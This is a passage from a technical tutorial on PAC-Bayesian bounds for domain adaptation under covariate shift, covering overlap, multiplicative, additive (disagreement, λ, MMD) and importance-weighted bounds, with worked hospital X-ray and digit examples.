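Overlap also becomes harder to satisfy as inputs become more detailed. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study this for treated and untreated patients in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, but the mathematics is the same for source and target. Their condition, *strict overlap*, requires that for every input, the probability of belonging to each group is at least some fixed η > 0. By Bayes' rule, this keeps w between two fixed limits. No classifier can then tell the groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η, however many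 features it uses.

Strict overlap also limits how far the average input can differ between the source and target groups, and this limit does not grow with the number of features if they are independent. With β = 11 and independent pixels of standard deviation 1, the Euclidean distance between the average source image and the average target image is at most √10, or about 3.2. The average difference per pixel is therefore at most 0.1 for a 32 by 32 image and 0.014 for a 224 by 224 image. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that with enough features, the groups cannot differ noticeably in all of them.

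Enabe and Provasi's example with normal distributions shows how quickly importance weighting degrades as the number of features grows. If the means of d independent features each differ by 0.1 standard deviations between source and target, the average squared weight is exp(0.01·d). This is 2.7 for 100 features and about 28,000 for 1,024 features. With 1,024 features, 10,000 source examples are about as informative as one target example. The source can still produce every input the target can, so the two distributions technically overlap, but the overlap is useless for estimation.

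However, the limit is much weaker for strongly correlated features, such as the pixels of real images. If one factor, such as brightness, drives most of the variation, a difference in that factor between the groups can change every pixel without breaking strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues' result therefore gives reason to doubt that β is small for images, but doesn't prove that it is large.

They also show that if source and target differ only through a summary of the input, overlap in the summary is enough. Breitholtz and Johansson suggest looking for overlap in a representation that captures, say, the digit but not the style of the photograph. However, covariate shift in the pixels does not guarantee covariate shift in the representation, because the representation may discard information that matters for the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* includes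 a term for this lost information in its bound on the target risk.

### Why covariate shift cannot be verified

Unlabelled data give some evidence about whether overlap holds, but not about whether covariate shift does. The second hospital's radiologists might record doubtful findings as the first hospital's do, or the opposite way. Covariate shift holds only in the first case, but the labelled source images and unlabelled target images are the same in both, so no test computed from them can distinguish the two.

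Algorithms that estimate neither w nor β face the same obstacle. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), the learner compares unlabelled target inputs with the source and refuses to output a network if it detects a harmful shift. If it does output a network, that network's target error is, with high probability, at most the sum of the lowest source error that any network of the given type can reach, the smallest combined error on source and target that a single such network can reach, and a small tolerance. The method assumes nothing about the target inputs, but the second term also makes many older bounds impossible to compute. If the labels mean something different at the second hospital, that term is large and the guarantee is weak.

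A small number of target labels can at least reveal when a bound is badly wrong. Suppose the bound on the target risk is 0.10 and a radiologist labels 50 randomly chosen target images. If the random classifier, drawing fresh weights for each image, errs on 12 of them, the bound is almost certainly wrong, because a classifier with a risk of 10% would make 12 or more errors only about 0.3% of the time.

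## The multiplicative form

The second hospital (the target) has images but no labels, so any evidence about errors has to come from the first (the source). Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016) reduce this dependence in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* by splitting the target risk into two parts. They measure the part that needs no labels directly on target inputs. They measure the other part on the source and multiply it by β.

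### Splitting the risk into disagreement and joint error

Draw two networks independently from the posterior and give both the same labelled image. If there are only two possible labels, the networks disagree exactly when one of them errs and the other does not. Together they therefore make one error if they disagree, two if both err, and none otherwise. Averaged over images and pairs of networks, the number of errors is d + 2e, where d is the disagreement and e the joint error. It is also 2R, because each network errs with probability R. Hence

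R = d/2 + e

Suppose 10% of the posterior's networks misclassify a certain image. Two networks drawn independently from the posterior both misclassify it with probability 0.01 and disagree with probability 0.18. Half the disagreement plus the joint error equals the 10% error rate, since 0.18/2 + 0.01 = 0.10. If all the networks misclassify the image, the disagreement d is 0 and the joint error e is 1. Disagreement thus reflects errors that depend on the noise in the weights, while joint error mostly reflects errors that the networks share. In a narrow posterior, the networks label almost every image alike, so nearly all of the risk is joint error.

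Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* that the equality fails with more than two labels. If one network takes a handwritten 3 for a 5 and the other takes it for an 8, they make two errors, but d + 2e counts three. They treat this as a weakness of all the bounds from Germain's group. The multiplicative form remains valid, however, because d/2 + e can only overcount errors and is therefore still an upper limit on R. The additive form subtracts one such sum from another, so the same argument does not show that it is valid.

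### From source to target

The disagreement on the target, d(T), involves no labels, so unlabelled target images are enough to estimate it. The joint error on the target, e(T), does involve labels. Under covariate shift and overlap, it equals the source average of w(x) times an indicator that is 1 if both networks err and 0 otherwise. Since w(x) is never above β, e(T) is at most β·e(S), where e(S) is the joint error on the source. This gives

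R(T) ≤ d(T)/2 + β·e(S)

If the source and target distributions are the same, β is 1 and the two sides are equal.

The inequality holds however the labelling changes, because Germain and colleagues define β as the largest ratio over pairs of an input and a label. Assuming covariate shift lets the practitioner compute β from inputs alone. Suppose an image has w = 6, and radiologists would call it diseased 50% of the time at the first hospital and 80% of the time at the second. The ratio for this image with the label "diseased" is 6 × 0.8/0.5 = 9.6, and finding it requires target labels.

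If overlap fails, the bound has an extra term, η. It is the probability that a target example lies outside what the source can produce, multiplied by the highest risk that any network of the given type has on such examples. Suppose 5% of the second hospital's images show children and the first hospital treats no children. Some network will misclassify nearly all of these images, so η is about 0.05.

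### The finite-sample bound

d(T) and e(S) are averages over whole distributions, but the hospital has only samples. Germain and colleagues therefore treat a pair of networks as a single object, with a loss of 1 on an image if the two networks disagree (for d) or both err (for e). A PAC-Bayes bound for losses between 0 and 1 then applies to the pairs.

KL appears doubled because the prior and posterior are over pairs of hypotheses. The prior gives the pair (h, h′) the density π(h)·π(h′), and the posterior gives it ρ(h)·ρ(h′). The logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior is ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(ρ(h′)/π(h′)), and each term averages to KL(ρ‖π) under the posterior.

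The bound they apply comes from Olivier Catoni. For any constant b > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ b′ · [loss on the sample + (KL + ln(1/δ))/(m·b)], where b′ = b/(1 − exp(−b))

They use it once for the disagreement on the n target inputs, with a constant a, and once for the joint error on the m source examples, with b. Each use gets half of δ. With hats for sample values and a′ = a/(1 − exp(−a)), the full bound is

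R(T) ≤ a′·d̂(T)/2 + b′·β·ê(S) + [a′/(n·a) + b′·β/(m·b)] · (2·KL + ln(2/δ)) + η

Breitholtz and Johansson state this version for neural networks. Apart from notation, it matches the one in Germain and colleagues' 2020 article, where a is called c and b′ already includes β. Both are slightly looser than the proof requires. Only half of the disagreement enters the risk, so a′/(2n·a) could replace a′/(n·a).

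β multiplies the source part of the complexity term as well as ê(S), because the proof multiplies the whole upper limit on e(S), including its allowance for sampling error. The disagreement needs no such factor, since its sample already comes from the target. In effect, m source examples count as only m/β. And since b′/b is always above 1, the bound can never fall below 2·β·KL/m. With β = 6 and 5,000 evaluation images, it is vacuous once KL exceeds about 417 nats, which rules out the hospital's random prior and its 5,000 nats.

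The constants a and b have to be fixed before seeing the data, or chosen from a list with a union bound. A large b shrinks the complexity term but inflates ê(S). Breitholtz and Johansson tried 17 values of each, from 0.001 to 100,000, and corrected for all 289 combinations, which adds 5.7 nats to ln(2/δ). Correcting for 17 would be enough, adding 2.8 nats, because a affects only the disagreement and b only the joint error.

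One can also avoid the constants altogether. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, bound the joint error (their "tandem loss") without any shift, and note that the coin-flip form is tighter for it than a form with a tunable constant. The hospital can therefore take the largest e(S) with

kl(ê(S)‖e(S)) ≤ (2·KL + ln(4√m/δ)) / m

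and do the same for d(T) with n in place of m.

### Estimating the terms

Both d̂(T) and ê(S) can be estimated with pairs of networks drawn from the posterior. The estimate of d̂(T) is the share of unlabelled target images that the two networks label differently. The estimate of ê(S) is the share of labelled source examples that both networks get wrong, using only examples that did not shape the prior. KL is the same as in the basic bound, and β comes from the methods of the previous section.

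Suppose the hospital has 5,000 images of each kind, with KL = 50, β = 6 and δ = 0.05, and finds a target disagreement of 0.04 and a source joint error of 0.01. The coin-flip version gives:

| Term | On the sample | Upper limit | Factor | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on the target | 0.04 | 0.095 | 1/2 | 0.047 |
| Joint error on the source | 0.01 | 0.046 | β = 6 | 0.278 |
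| Total | | | | 0.326 |

Catoni's version gives 0.346 with a = b = 1, the best constants from the list of 17. Without any allowance for sampling error, the total would be 0.08, so most of the bound comes from sampling uncertainty about the joint error, which is multiplied by six.

Ten times as many unlabelled target images would lower the bound by only 0.02. The hospital would gain far more from extra source labels or a better prior. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, though, and *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) used a large unlabelled sample to estimate the disagreement precisely.

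Breitholtz and Johansson averaged over five sampled pairs, so their values are estimates. A strict certificate needs a finite-sampling correction for both d̂(T) and ê(S), and β multiplies the corrected ê(S). With δ′ = 0.01, the correction raises ê(S) from 0.010 to 0.024 for 1,000 pairs, but only to 0.0109 for 150,000 pairs.

### A finite moment instead of the maximum

A single rare kind of image can make β enormous. Germain and colleagues therefore prove a more general result, in which an average power of the density ratio replaces its maximum. It rests on Hölder's inequality. For two non-negative quantities, the average of their product is at most (average of the first to the power q)^(1/q) times (average of the second to the power p)^(1/p), where 1/p = 1 − 1/q. Take w(x) as the first quantity and the indicator that both networks err as the second. Raising an indicator to a power does not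 change it, so

e(T) ≤ β_q · e(S)^(1 − 1/q), where β_q = (source average of w^q)^(1/q)

As q grows, β_q approaches β and the exponent approaches 1, which recovers the earlier bound. For q = 2, β_q is the square root of the average squared weight, which determines the effective sample size. Both papers state the result for every q > 0, but the Hölder step needs q > 1, and the result is false for q < 1. For example, if every network errs on every image, e(T) is 1, but β_q is below 1 unless all the weights are equal.

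In the digit task, the largest weight is 11 but the average squared weight is only 2.9, so a bound that uses the second moment of the weights can be tighter than one that uses the largest weight. The table gives the upper limit on e(T) for three values of e(S).

| Joint error on the source | Maximum (β = 11) | q = 3 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
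| 5% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The moment gives the tighter bound when large weights are rare and the joint error is not too small. A real calculation uses the row for the *upper limit* on e(S), such as the hospital's 0.046, so the moment will help more often than it would at the sample values.

The multiplicative form is no use in the X-ray task. The weights there are either 0 or β, so the Hölder bound equals (β·e(S))^(1 − 1/q), which is larger than β·e(S) whenever β·e(S) is below 1.

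For some shifts, only the moment gives a finite bound. In Enabe and Provasi's example with two normal distributions, β is infinite, but every β_q is finite. With means half a standard deviation apart and a source joint error of 1%, the bound on e(T) is 0.113 for q = 2 and 0.040 for q = 6. If the moments are known, the inequality holds for all q > 1 at once, so the best q can be chosen after seeing the data without loosening the bound. If the moments are estimated, the sample may have missed the largest weights.

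How much this would gain for neural networks is still an open question. Germain and colleagues derived the finite-sample bound only for the maximum, to get a simpler algorithm, and Breitholtz and Johansson left the moments out of their experiments.

### What a single number buys, and what it costs

The multiplicative form is attractive because it needs only one number for the shift, β, rather than a weight for every example. This number can sometimes be derived from how the target arose. Setting β too high loosens the bound but leaves it valid, whereas wrong weights can make an importance-weighted bound fall below the true risk.

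β and η also stay the same whatever the posterior, so training can ignore η and treat β as a setting to tune. Germain and colleagues did this for linear classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They trained on 2,000 labelled reviews of one type of product and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another. Over twelve pairs of product types, the average target error was 20.0%, compared with 23.1% for a support vector machine trained on the source alone. But a β chosen because it trains a good classifier need not be the true maximum, so it gives no guarantee.

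The drawback is that the bound multiplies every joint error by β, wherever it occurs. In the digit task, a typical MNIST zero is eleven times rarer in the target than in the source, so its weight is 0.09. If both networks misclassify it, the bound gives the error a weight of 11, which is 121 times its correct weight. In the X-ray task, 91% of the source images come from CheXpert and never occur in the target, yet a joint error on one of them raises the bound as much as any other joint error.

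If the shared errors fall evenly across the source, e(T) equals e(S), so the bound overstates e(T) by a factor of β. β·e(S) equals e(T) only if all the shared errors fall on images with the largest weight. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the multiplicative form does worst when inputs with high loss are rarer in the target than in the source. This could happen if the first hospital's hardest images came from an old scanner that the second hospital doesn't have. The network would then do better at the second hospital than at the first, but the bound would still multiply its errors on the old scanner's images by six.

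## The additive form

The additive form adds terms for the gap between source and target to the source risk, without multiplying that risk by a factor β. The underlying inequality assumes neither covariate shift nor overlap, but computing one of the bound's terms requires target labels.

### From the source risk to the target risk

For two classes, the risk is half the disagreement plus the joint error, on the source and on the target alike. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

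R(T) − R(S) = ½·[d(T) − d(S)] + [e(T) − e(S)]

Taking the absolute value of each bracket can only increase the right-hand side, so

R(T) ≤ R(S) + ½·|d(T) − d(S)| + λ, where λ = |e(T) − e(S)|

Germain and colleagues call |d(T) − d(S)| the *domain disagreement*. Unlabelled images from both hospitals are enough to estimate it.

Suppose the hospital's random classifier has a disagreement of 0.02 and a joint error of 0.01 on the source, so its source risk is 0.02/2 + 0.01 = 0.02. If its target disagreement is 0.04, half the difference in disagreement is 0.01, and the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 + λ. If the joint error at the second hospital is 0.03, λ is 0.02 and the bound is 0.05, which equals the target risk.

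The bound is exact whenever disagreement and joint error are both at least as high in the target as in the source. If the target is easier, the absolute values add the improvement instead of subtracting it, so the bound can never fall below the source risk. For example, with a target disagreement of 0.01 and a target joint error of 0.005, the target risk is 0.01 but the bound is 0.03.

The group's first version of the bound, from 2013, used the whole domain disagreement instead of half of it and had a different last term. That term was the target risk of the best possible posterior plus the rates at which its networks disagree with those of ρ on the source and on the target. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) replaced this term with λ because the old term does not vanish when source and target are the same. If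 the best posterior has a risk of 0.01 and its networks disagree with those of ρ on 2% of images, the old bound is 0.07 for a source risk of 0.02, even with no shift.

### The bound on finite samples

With m source examples and m target inputs, any constants ω and a above zero fixed in advance, and probability at least 1 − δ, the published bound is

R(T) ≤ ω′·r + ½·a′·|d̂(T) − d̂(S)| + (ω′/ω + a′/a)·(KL + ln(3/δ))/m + λ + ½·(a′ − 1)

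where r is the empirical source risk, ω′ = ω/(1 − exp(−ω)) and a′ = 2a/(1 − exp(−2a)).

Germain and colleagues apply Catoni's bound directly to the source risk. For the domain disagreement, they pair each source image with a target image, so the two samples must have the same size. They give a pair of networks a loss of 1 if the two disagree only on the target image, 0 if only on the source image, and ½ otherwise. The average loss is ½ + ½·[d(T) − d(S)]. They bound this average, then repeat the step with source and target swapped to cover the absolute value.

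This pairing loosens the bound, because Catoni's bound is tightest for losses near zero and here the average loss is near ½ however rarely the networks disagree. A tighter method applies the coin-flip form to each disagreement separately and subtracts the lower limit on one from the upper limit on the other. It also allows samples of different sizes. The table shows both versions for 5,000 images of each kind, KL = 50 and δ = 0.05. The published version uses ω = 1 and a = 0.1, the best of the 17 values Breitholtz and Johansson tried for each, and includes the correction for trying them.

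| Term | On the samples | Published version | Coin-flip version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source risk | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Half the domain disagreement | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.046 |
| Total | 0.030 + λ | 0.238 + λ | 0.095 + λ |

### The worst case over all pairs

The additive form descends from a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed between 2007 and 2010. It holds for every single network h of a given architecture:

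R(T) ≤ R(S) + D + C

C is the lowest sum of source and target risk that a single network of this architecture can reach. D resembles the domain disagreement, but it is a maximum instead of an average. It is the largest absolute difference, over all pairs of networks, between the rate at which the two disagree on the target and the rate at which they disagree on the source.

In 2009 Yishay Mansour and colleagues used the same D to bound how much h's target risk exceeds that of the best network for the target. The bound's other two terms are how often h disagrees with the best network for the source, and how often the two best networks disagree with each other, both measured on the source. Germain and colleagues note that the error term in Ben-David's bound can be three times as large as the one in this bound.

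An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the domain disagreement is never larger than D, and it can be much smaller. In the X-ray task, a network that labels every image "healthy" and one that labels only the ChestX-ray14 images "diseased" disagree on every target image and on 9.1% of source images, so D is at least 0.91 if the architecture can represent both. D also does not depend on the trained network, so, as Sicilia and colleagues point out, it is the same for a random initialisation and a carefully trained solution.

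Finding the maximum exactly is also intractable for neural networks. Gradient descent finds a pair with a large difference, but a worse pair may exist, so Breitholtz and Johansson warn that such approximations give a lower limit on the maximum, but the bound needs an upper limit. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reports that estimating distances of this kind can be intractable even for simple classes of classifiers.

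Averaging over the posterior solves this problem but moves some of the difficulty into λ. Suppose some network does well at both hospitals, but the network trained at the first hospital fails at the second. Then C is small and D is large. In the additive form, the domain disagreement may also be small, in which case λ has to be large enough to account for the failure.

Stavropoulos proposes replacing R(S) + D with a single quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*. This is the largest value, over all candidate networks f, of the rate at which h and f disagree on the target minus f's source risk. Computing it requires no target labels. The target risk is at most this error plus C. This bound improves on the older one, but it still includes C, which is unavoidable in the worst case, and a maximum over all candidates.

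### Why λ matters most when the rest is small

The domain disagreement doesn't depend on labels, so a change in labelling shows up only in λ. If radiologists at the second hospital reverse the label on 5% of the images that the networks would otherwise classify correctly, the domain disagreement stays the same, but λ can rise by almost 0.05.

Germain and colleagues assume that λ is small and neglect it when they train linear classifiers on the other terms. This is riskier than neglecting a constant because λ depends on the posterior, so training can lower all the other terms while λ rises.

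The λ term matters more as the other terms in the bound shrink. A learned prior makes the KL term small, training makes the source risk small, and a narrow posterior makes the networks agree on almost every image. Breitholtz and Johansson observe that λ then makes up most of the bound. The next table shows this for two posteriors with the same source and target risk.

| Quantity | Wide posterior | Narrow posterior |
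|---|---|---|
| Source risk | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Disagreement on the source | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement on the target | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| Half the domain disagreement | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| λ | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Target risk | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Unlabelled images are enough to estimate 0.03 of the 0.08 increase in risk with the wide posterior, but only 0.001 with the narrow one. As the width shrinks to zero, both disagreements vanish and the joint error becomes the risk. The bound is then R(T) ≤ R(S) + |R(T) − R(S)|, which is true but useless because computing it requires the target risk.

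### What one can find out about λ without target labels

Under covariate shift and overlap, λ is the absolute value of the source average of (w(x) − 1) times an indicator that is 1 if both networks err. This expression allows three approaches.

The simplest way to bound λ uses β. Since e(T) is at most β·e(S), λ is at most (β − 1)·e(S) when β is 2 or more. For the hospital, with β = 6 and an upper limit of 0.046 on e(S), this adds 0.23 to the 0.095 in the table, for a total of about 0.33, compared with 0.326 from the multiplicative form. Germain and colleagues prove that, before sampling error, the two forms coincide after this substitution if disagreement and joint error are both higher on the target than on the source, and that the multiplicative form is tighter otherwise. There is therefore no reason to use the additive form if λ is bounded through β.

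The 2015 paper by Germain and colleagues instead applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the same average and obtains

λ ≤ √(χ²·e(S))

where χ² is the average squared weight minus 1. In the digit task χ² is 1.9 and β is 11. For a source joint error of 1%, the limit on λ is 0.14, compared with 0.10 through β. For 5% it is 0.31, compared with 0.50.

The third approach estimates λ with importance weights. If both networks in the sampled pairs err on 50 of the 5,000 source images, and those images have an average weight of 3, the estimate of e(T) is 0.03 and the estimate of λ is 0.02. This requires no search over networks, whereas estimating Ben-David's C the same way would require finding the network with the smallest combined error.

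However, an estimate does not certify e(T). That requires dividing the weighted losses by β, applying a PAC-Bayes bound, and multiplying the result by β. In this example, the coin-flip form then guarantees only that e(T) is at most about 0.22. Anyone who trusts the weights can also apply them directly to the source errors, which removes the need for λ.

### More than two labels

The additive form splits the risk into disagreement and joint error, and this split is exact only for two labels. Germain and colleagues left the extension to more than two labels open, and Sicilia and colleagues published the first PAC-Bayes adaptation bound for that case in 2022.

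They return to the kind of argument behind Ben-David's bound, which works for any number of labels. If h errs on an image, then either h disagrees with some reference network or the reference network errs. Their bound is

R(T) ≤ r + (average of D_h over the posterior) + Ĉ + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

D_h is Ben-David's maximum with one network of the pair fixed at h, so it changes as h is trained and is never larger than D. Ĉ is the smallest combined error on the two samples rather than on the distributions.

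The margin depends on n, the number of unlabelled target images, and not on the number of source labels. This is because the target images have true labels, although nobody has seen them, so a standard PAC-Bayes bound can link the target risk to the error rate on the target sample. The remaining steps compare the source and target samples directly.

In research settings with target labels, one can easily bound Ĉ from above by training a network on both labelled samples and adding its two error rates, with no need for held-out data. At the second hospital, Ĉ is as unknown as λ. D_h still contains a maximum over networks, which Sicilia and colleagues approximate by training a classifier on a surrogate loss. Their bound extends the theory to multiclass problems, but because of these two terms it does not give a number that one can certify.

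### Comparing the inputs alone

Breitholtz and Johansson build another additive bound, which avoids both λ and the disagreement. It measures the shift with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. The calculation needs a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two images. They use

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2κ²))

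which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they grow further apart than the width κ. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two source images) + (average similarity of two target images) − 2·(average similarity of a source and a target image)

If the average similarity is 0.50 between two images from the same hospital and 0.42 between two images from different hospitals, MMD² is 0.16 and MMD is 0.4. Because of the square root, even a cross-hospital similarity of 0.495 gives an MMD of 0.1.

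MMD also has a second definition, which makes it useful for bounds. It is the largest difference between the target average and the source average of any function in a certain family of smooth functions. If the classifier's expected loss, as a function of the image, belongs to this family, then the target risk exceeds the source risk by at most MMD. Adding this to McAllester's linear form gives

R(T) ≤ r/γ + (KL + ln(2/δ))/(2γ(1 − γ)m) + MMD (estimated) + (2/√m)·(2 + √ln(4/δ))

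for m images from each hospital. The last term covers the sampling error in MMD. It is 0.116 for 5,000 images of each kind and 0.026 for 100,000, even if the hospitals do not differ at all.

The bound still needs covariate shift, so that the expected loss on a given image is the same at both hospitals. It does not need overlap, and it works for any number of labels. What replaces overlap is the smoothness assumption. For a function in the family, the values at two images differ by at most √(2 − 2k(x, y)), which is 0.2 for images with a similarity of 0.98. A single network breaks this rule, because its loss can jump from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Averaging over the posterior smooths the jump, but how much depends on the posterior's width. (Breitholtz and Johansson ask only that a function in the family bounds the loss. The proof needs the loss itself to belong to the family.)

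Nobody can test the assumption for images that the source cannot produce, because those images have no labels. Breitholtz and Johansson compare it to assuming that the smallest combined error is small. If the assumption is wrong, the true risk may exceed the bound.

The estimate also depends on κ. MMD is near zero when the width is very small, because no two different images count as similar, and when it is very large, because all of them do. Breitholtz and Johansson compute MMD for several widths, average each estimate over ten random shuffles of the data, and keep the largest average. This is cautious because the bound then covers a loss that is smooth at any of the widths tried. They do not adjust the estimates for sampling error, so their MMD values are not strict certificates.

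MMD on raw images tends to be large because it reflects every difference in the pixels, including those that do not cause errors. For example, the photographic backgrounds in MNIST-M increase it even when the network ignores them. The term does not depend on the network, so training cannot reduce it.

### Computing the distance on learned features

Training the network to reduce the MMD between source and target activations in a hidden layer can shrink the term. Adversarial networks instead train the features to make it harder for a second network to distinguish source from target. Training the features this way can improve accuracy, but it removes the guarantee, because covariate shift may hold for the pixels and not for the features.

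Suppose 10% of images at the first hospital and 30% at the second show disease, and training has made the features identically distributed at both. Any classifier that uses only these features labels the same share of images "diseased" at both hospitals. If its source risk is 0.02, that share is at most 12%, so it misses disease in at least 18% of the second hospital's images. Yet the MMD between the features is zero, and with a large sample the bound could be close to 0.02.

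*Domain adversarial neural networks for domain generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2023) describes two theoretical results that explain such failures. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues showed in 2019 that features which discard information about the input raise the smallest combined error. Han Zhao and colleagues proved in the same year that, when the label proportions differ enough between source and target, aligning the features while minimising the source error increases the target error. It is unclear how much harm discarding information does in practice, and Sicilia and his co-authors assume that the combined error stays small.

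Learned features also invalidate the allowance for sampling error, which is valid only if the kernel is fixed before anyone sees the images. Training selects features for which the estimated distance is small, so the estimate is too low. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to this case by accounting for every feature map that training could have chosen. For both MMD-based and adversarial networks, the number of images sufficient for their guarantee grows with the square of the network's width and the square of its depth.

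The analysis also covers training with a few labelled target examples and suggests giving them a weight proportional to the square root of their number. The second hospital has no such examples.

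## The importance-weighted form

The additive form includes a term, λ, that requires either target labels or a further bound. The importance-weighted form has no such term, because weighting the source errors by w(x) makes their average equal to the target risk. The remaining problem is to estimate that average from a sample.

### Deriving the bound

Give a network a loss of 1 on an image if it errs and 0 otherwise. Images of a given kind are w times as common in the target as in the source, and under covariate shift the network errs on them equally often in both. Hence, if overlap also holds,

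R(T) = source average of w(x) · loss

Breitholtz and Johansson turn this equality into a bound as follows.

1. Divide the weighted loss by β. It now lies between 0 and 1, as McAllester's linear form requires, and its source average is R(T)/β.
2. Apply the linear form to this rescaled loss. Its sample average is r_w/β, where r_w is the weighted empirical risk: the random classifier's weighted errors on the evaluation examples, added up and divided by m.
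3. Multiply both sides by β.

The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

R(T) ≤ r_w/γ + β·(KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

It assumes that the weights are exact, since errors in them bias r_w.

The hospital has 5,000 evaluation images, with KL = 50, δ = 0.05 and β = 6. As before, images with w = 6 make up 5% of the source, and the other 95% have a weight of 0.7/0.95 = 0.74. Suppose the random classifier misclassifies 100 images, 34 of them with w = 6. Then r_w is (34 × 6 + 66 × 0.74)/5,000, or about 0.05, compared with an unweighted error rate of 0.02. With γ = 0.6 the bound is 0.083 + 0.132, or about 0.216.

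### The best γ

Write K for (KL + ln(1/δ))/m. Since 1/(γ(1 − γ)) equals 1/γ + 1/(1 − γ), the bound is

(r_w + βK/2)/γ + (βK/2)/(1 − γ)

An expression of the form A/γ + B/(1 − γ) has its minimum, (√A + √B)², at γ = √A/(√A + √B). At the best γ the bound is therefore

(√(r_w + βK/2) + √(βK/2))²

This is the quadratic form from the case without shift, with r_w in place of r and βK in place of K. As in the multiplicative form, m source examples count as only m/β examples.

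When K is small, the bound is close to r_w + √(2βK·r_w), so its margin above r_w shrinks as the weighted error falls and as the sample size grows. If r_w is zero, the bound is exactly 2βK. When K is large, the complexity term dominates. The bound is at least r_w + 2βK, so it is vacuous once βK reaches ½, which happens for the hospital at a KL of about 414 nats. With a weighted error of 0.05, the hospital's bound is 0.092 at a KL of 5 nats, 0.216 at 50 and 1.31 at 500, and the best γ is 0.77, 0.62 and 0.52 respectively.

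The best γ depends on the evaluation data, so the closed form is not a certificate. A certificate requires choosing γ from a list fixed in advance, as for the basic bound. With the ten values used there, from 0.5 to 0.95, the hospital's bound is 0.222, only 0.006 looser than the closed form.

The choice of γ values to try matters more than the number of values. Breitholtz and Johansson tried seven: 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. The best γ is never below 0.5, so the first five are never optimal, and the list has nothing between 0.5 and 0.99. Suppose the weighted error is 0.10, β is 11, KL is 4 nats and there are 50,000 evaluation examples. The best γ is then about 0.9 and gives a bound of 0.12, while the best of the seven values gives 0.20. Their published bounds for this form may therefore be looser than necessary.

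### What it gains over the multiplicative form

The multiplicative form weights every joint error by β. In the importance-weighted form, β multiplies only the complexity term, and each error has its own weight. An error on a CheXpert image, for example, has weight zero, so it adds nothing to r_w.

Breitholtz and Johansson point out that when a learned prior gives a very small KL, the gap between the bound and the target risk comes almost entirely from the ln(1/δ) term and the error from sampling a finite number of networks.

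The derivation has two smaller advantages. It does not split the risk into disagreement and joint error, so it works for any number of labels. It also uses single networks instead of pairs, so the KL term appears once instead of twice. The linear form offsets this second advantage at low error rates, where it is looser than Catoni's inequality by the same factor of two.

In exchange, the practitioner needs an accurate weight for every evaluation example.

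### Where the factor β comes from

β enters because it is the largest possible value of the weighted loss, but a more careful derivation shows that the range is only a stand-in for something smaller. Let X be the weighted loss of a network on a random source example. Since X is never negative, exp(−λX) is at most 1 − λX + λ²X²/2 for any λ > 0. Using this instead of Hoeffding's inequality in Catoni's proof gives, for a λ fixed in advance,

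R(T) ≤ r_w + (λ/2)·V + (KL + ln(1/δ))/(λm)

where V is the source average of w²·loss, averaged over the posterior. β does not appear. The difficulty is that V is an average over the whole source distribution, and nobody knows it.

One way to bound V is to use w² · loss ≤ β·w·loss, which gives V ≤ β·R(T). Substituting this and solving for R(T) recovers the linear bound, with γ = 1 − λβ/2. The linear form therefore comes from assuming that every error has the largest weight, β.

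Another is to bound V by the average squared weight, since the loss is at most 1. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, do this for a single classifier with known weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ r_w + 2β·ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2·(average squared weight)·ln(1/δ)/m)

In the digit task the average squared weight is 2.9. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.063, including 0.004 from the β term. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, gives a margin of 0.19.

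However, this comparison overstates the benefit of using the second moment, because the linear form already improves on Hoeffding when errors are rare. Replacing β·R(T) with the average squared weight helps only if the linear bound exceeds (average squared weight)/β. That threshold is 0.27 in the digit task and 0.39 for the hospital. In the X-ray task, every weight is 0 or β, so the average squared weight equals β and the replacement never helps.

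The second moment is needed when β is infinite, as it is for two normal distributions with equal variance and different means. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) points out that β is infinite even when the means are only 0.05 apart and the average squared weight is 1.0025.

A finite second moment is not guaranteed either. For two normal distributions, it requires the source's standard deviation to be more than 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted examples, with source and target each a mixture of two normal distributions. When the source clusters were 0.3 times as wide as the target's, the classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. With a source this narrow, a few examples far from the centre carry nearly all the weight. At 0.75 times the width, learning converged quickly.

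They also prove a bound for unbounded weights that covers a whole family of classifiers, but its margin shrinks like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). The bound also depends on a quantity related to the VC dimension, which makes it useless for large networks. The PAC-Bayes inequality above does not depend on that quantity.

### Estimating the second moment

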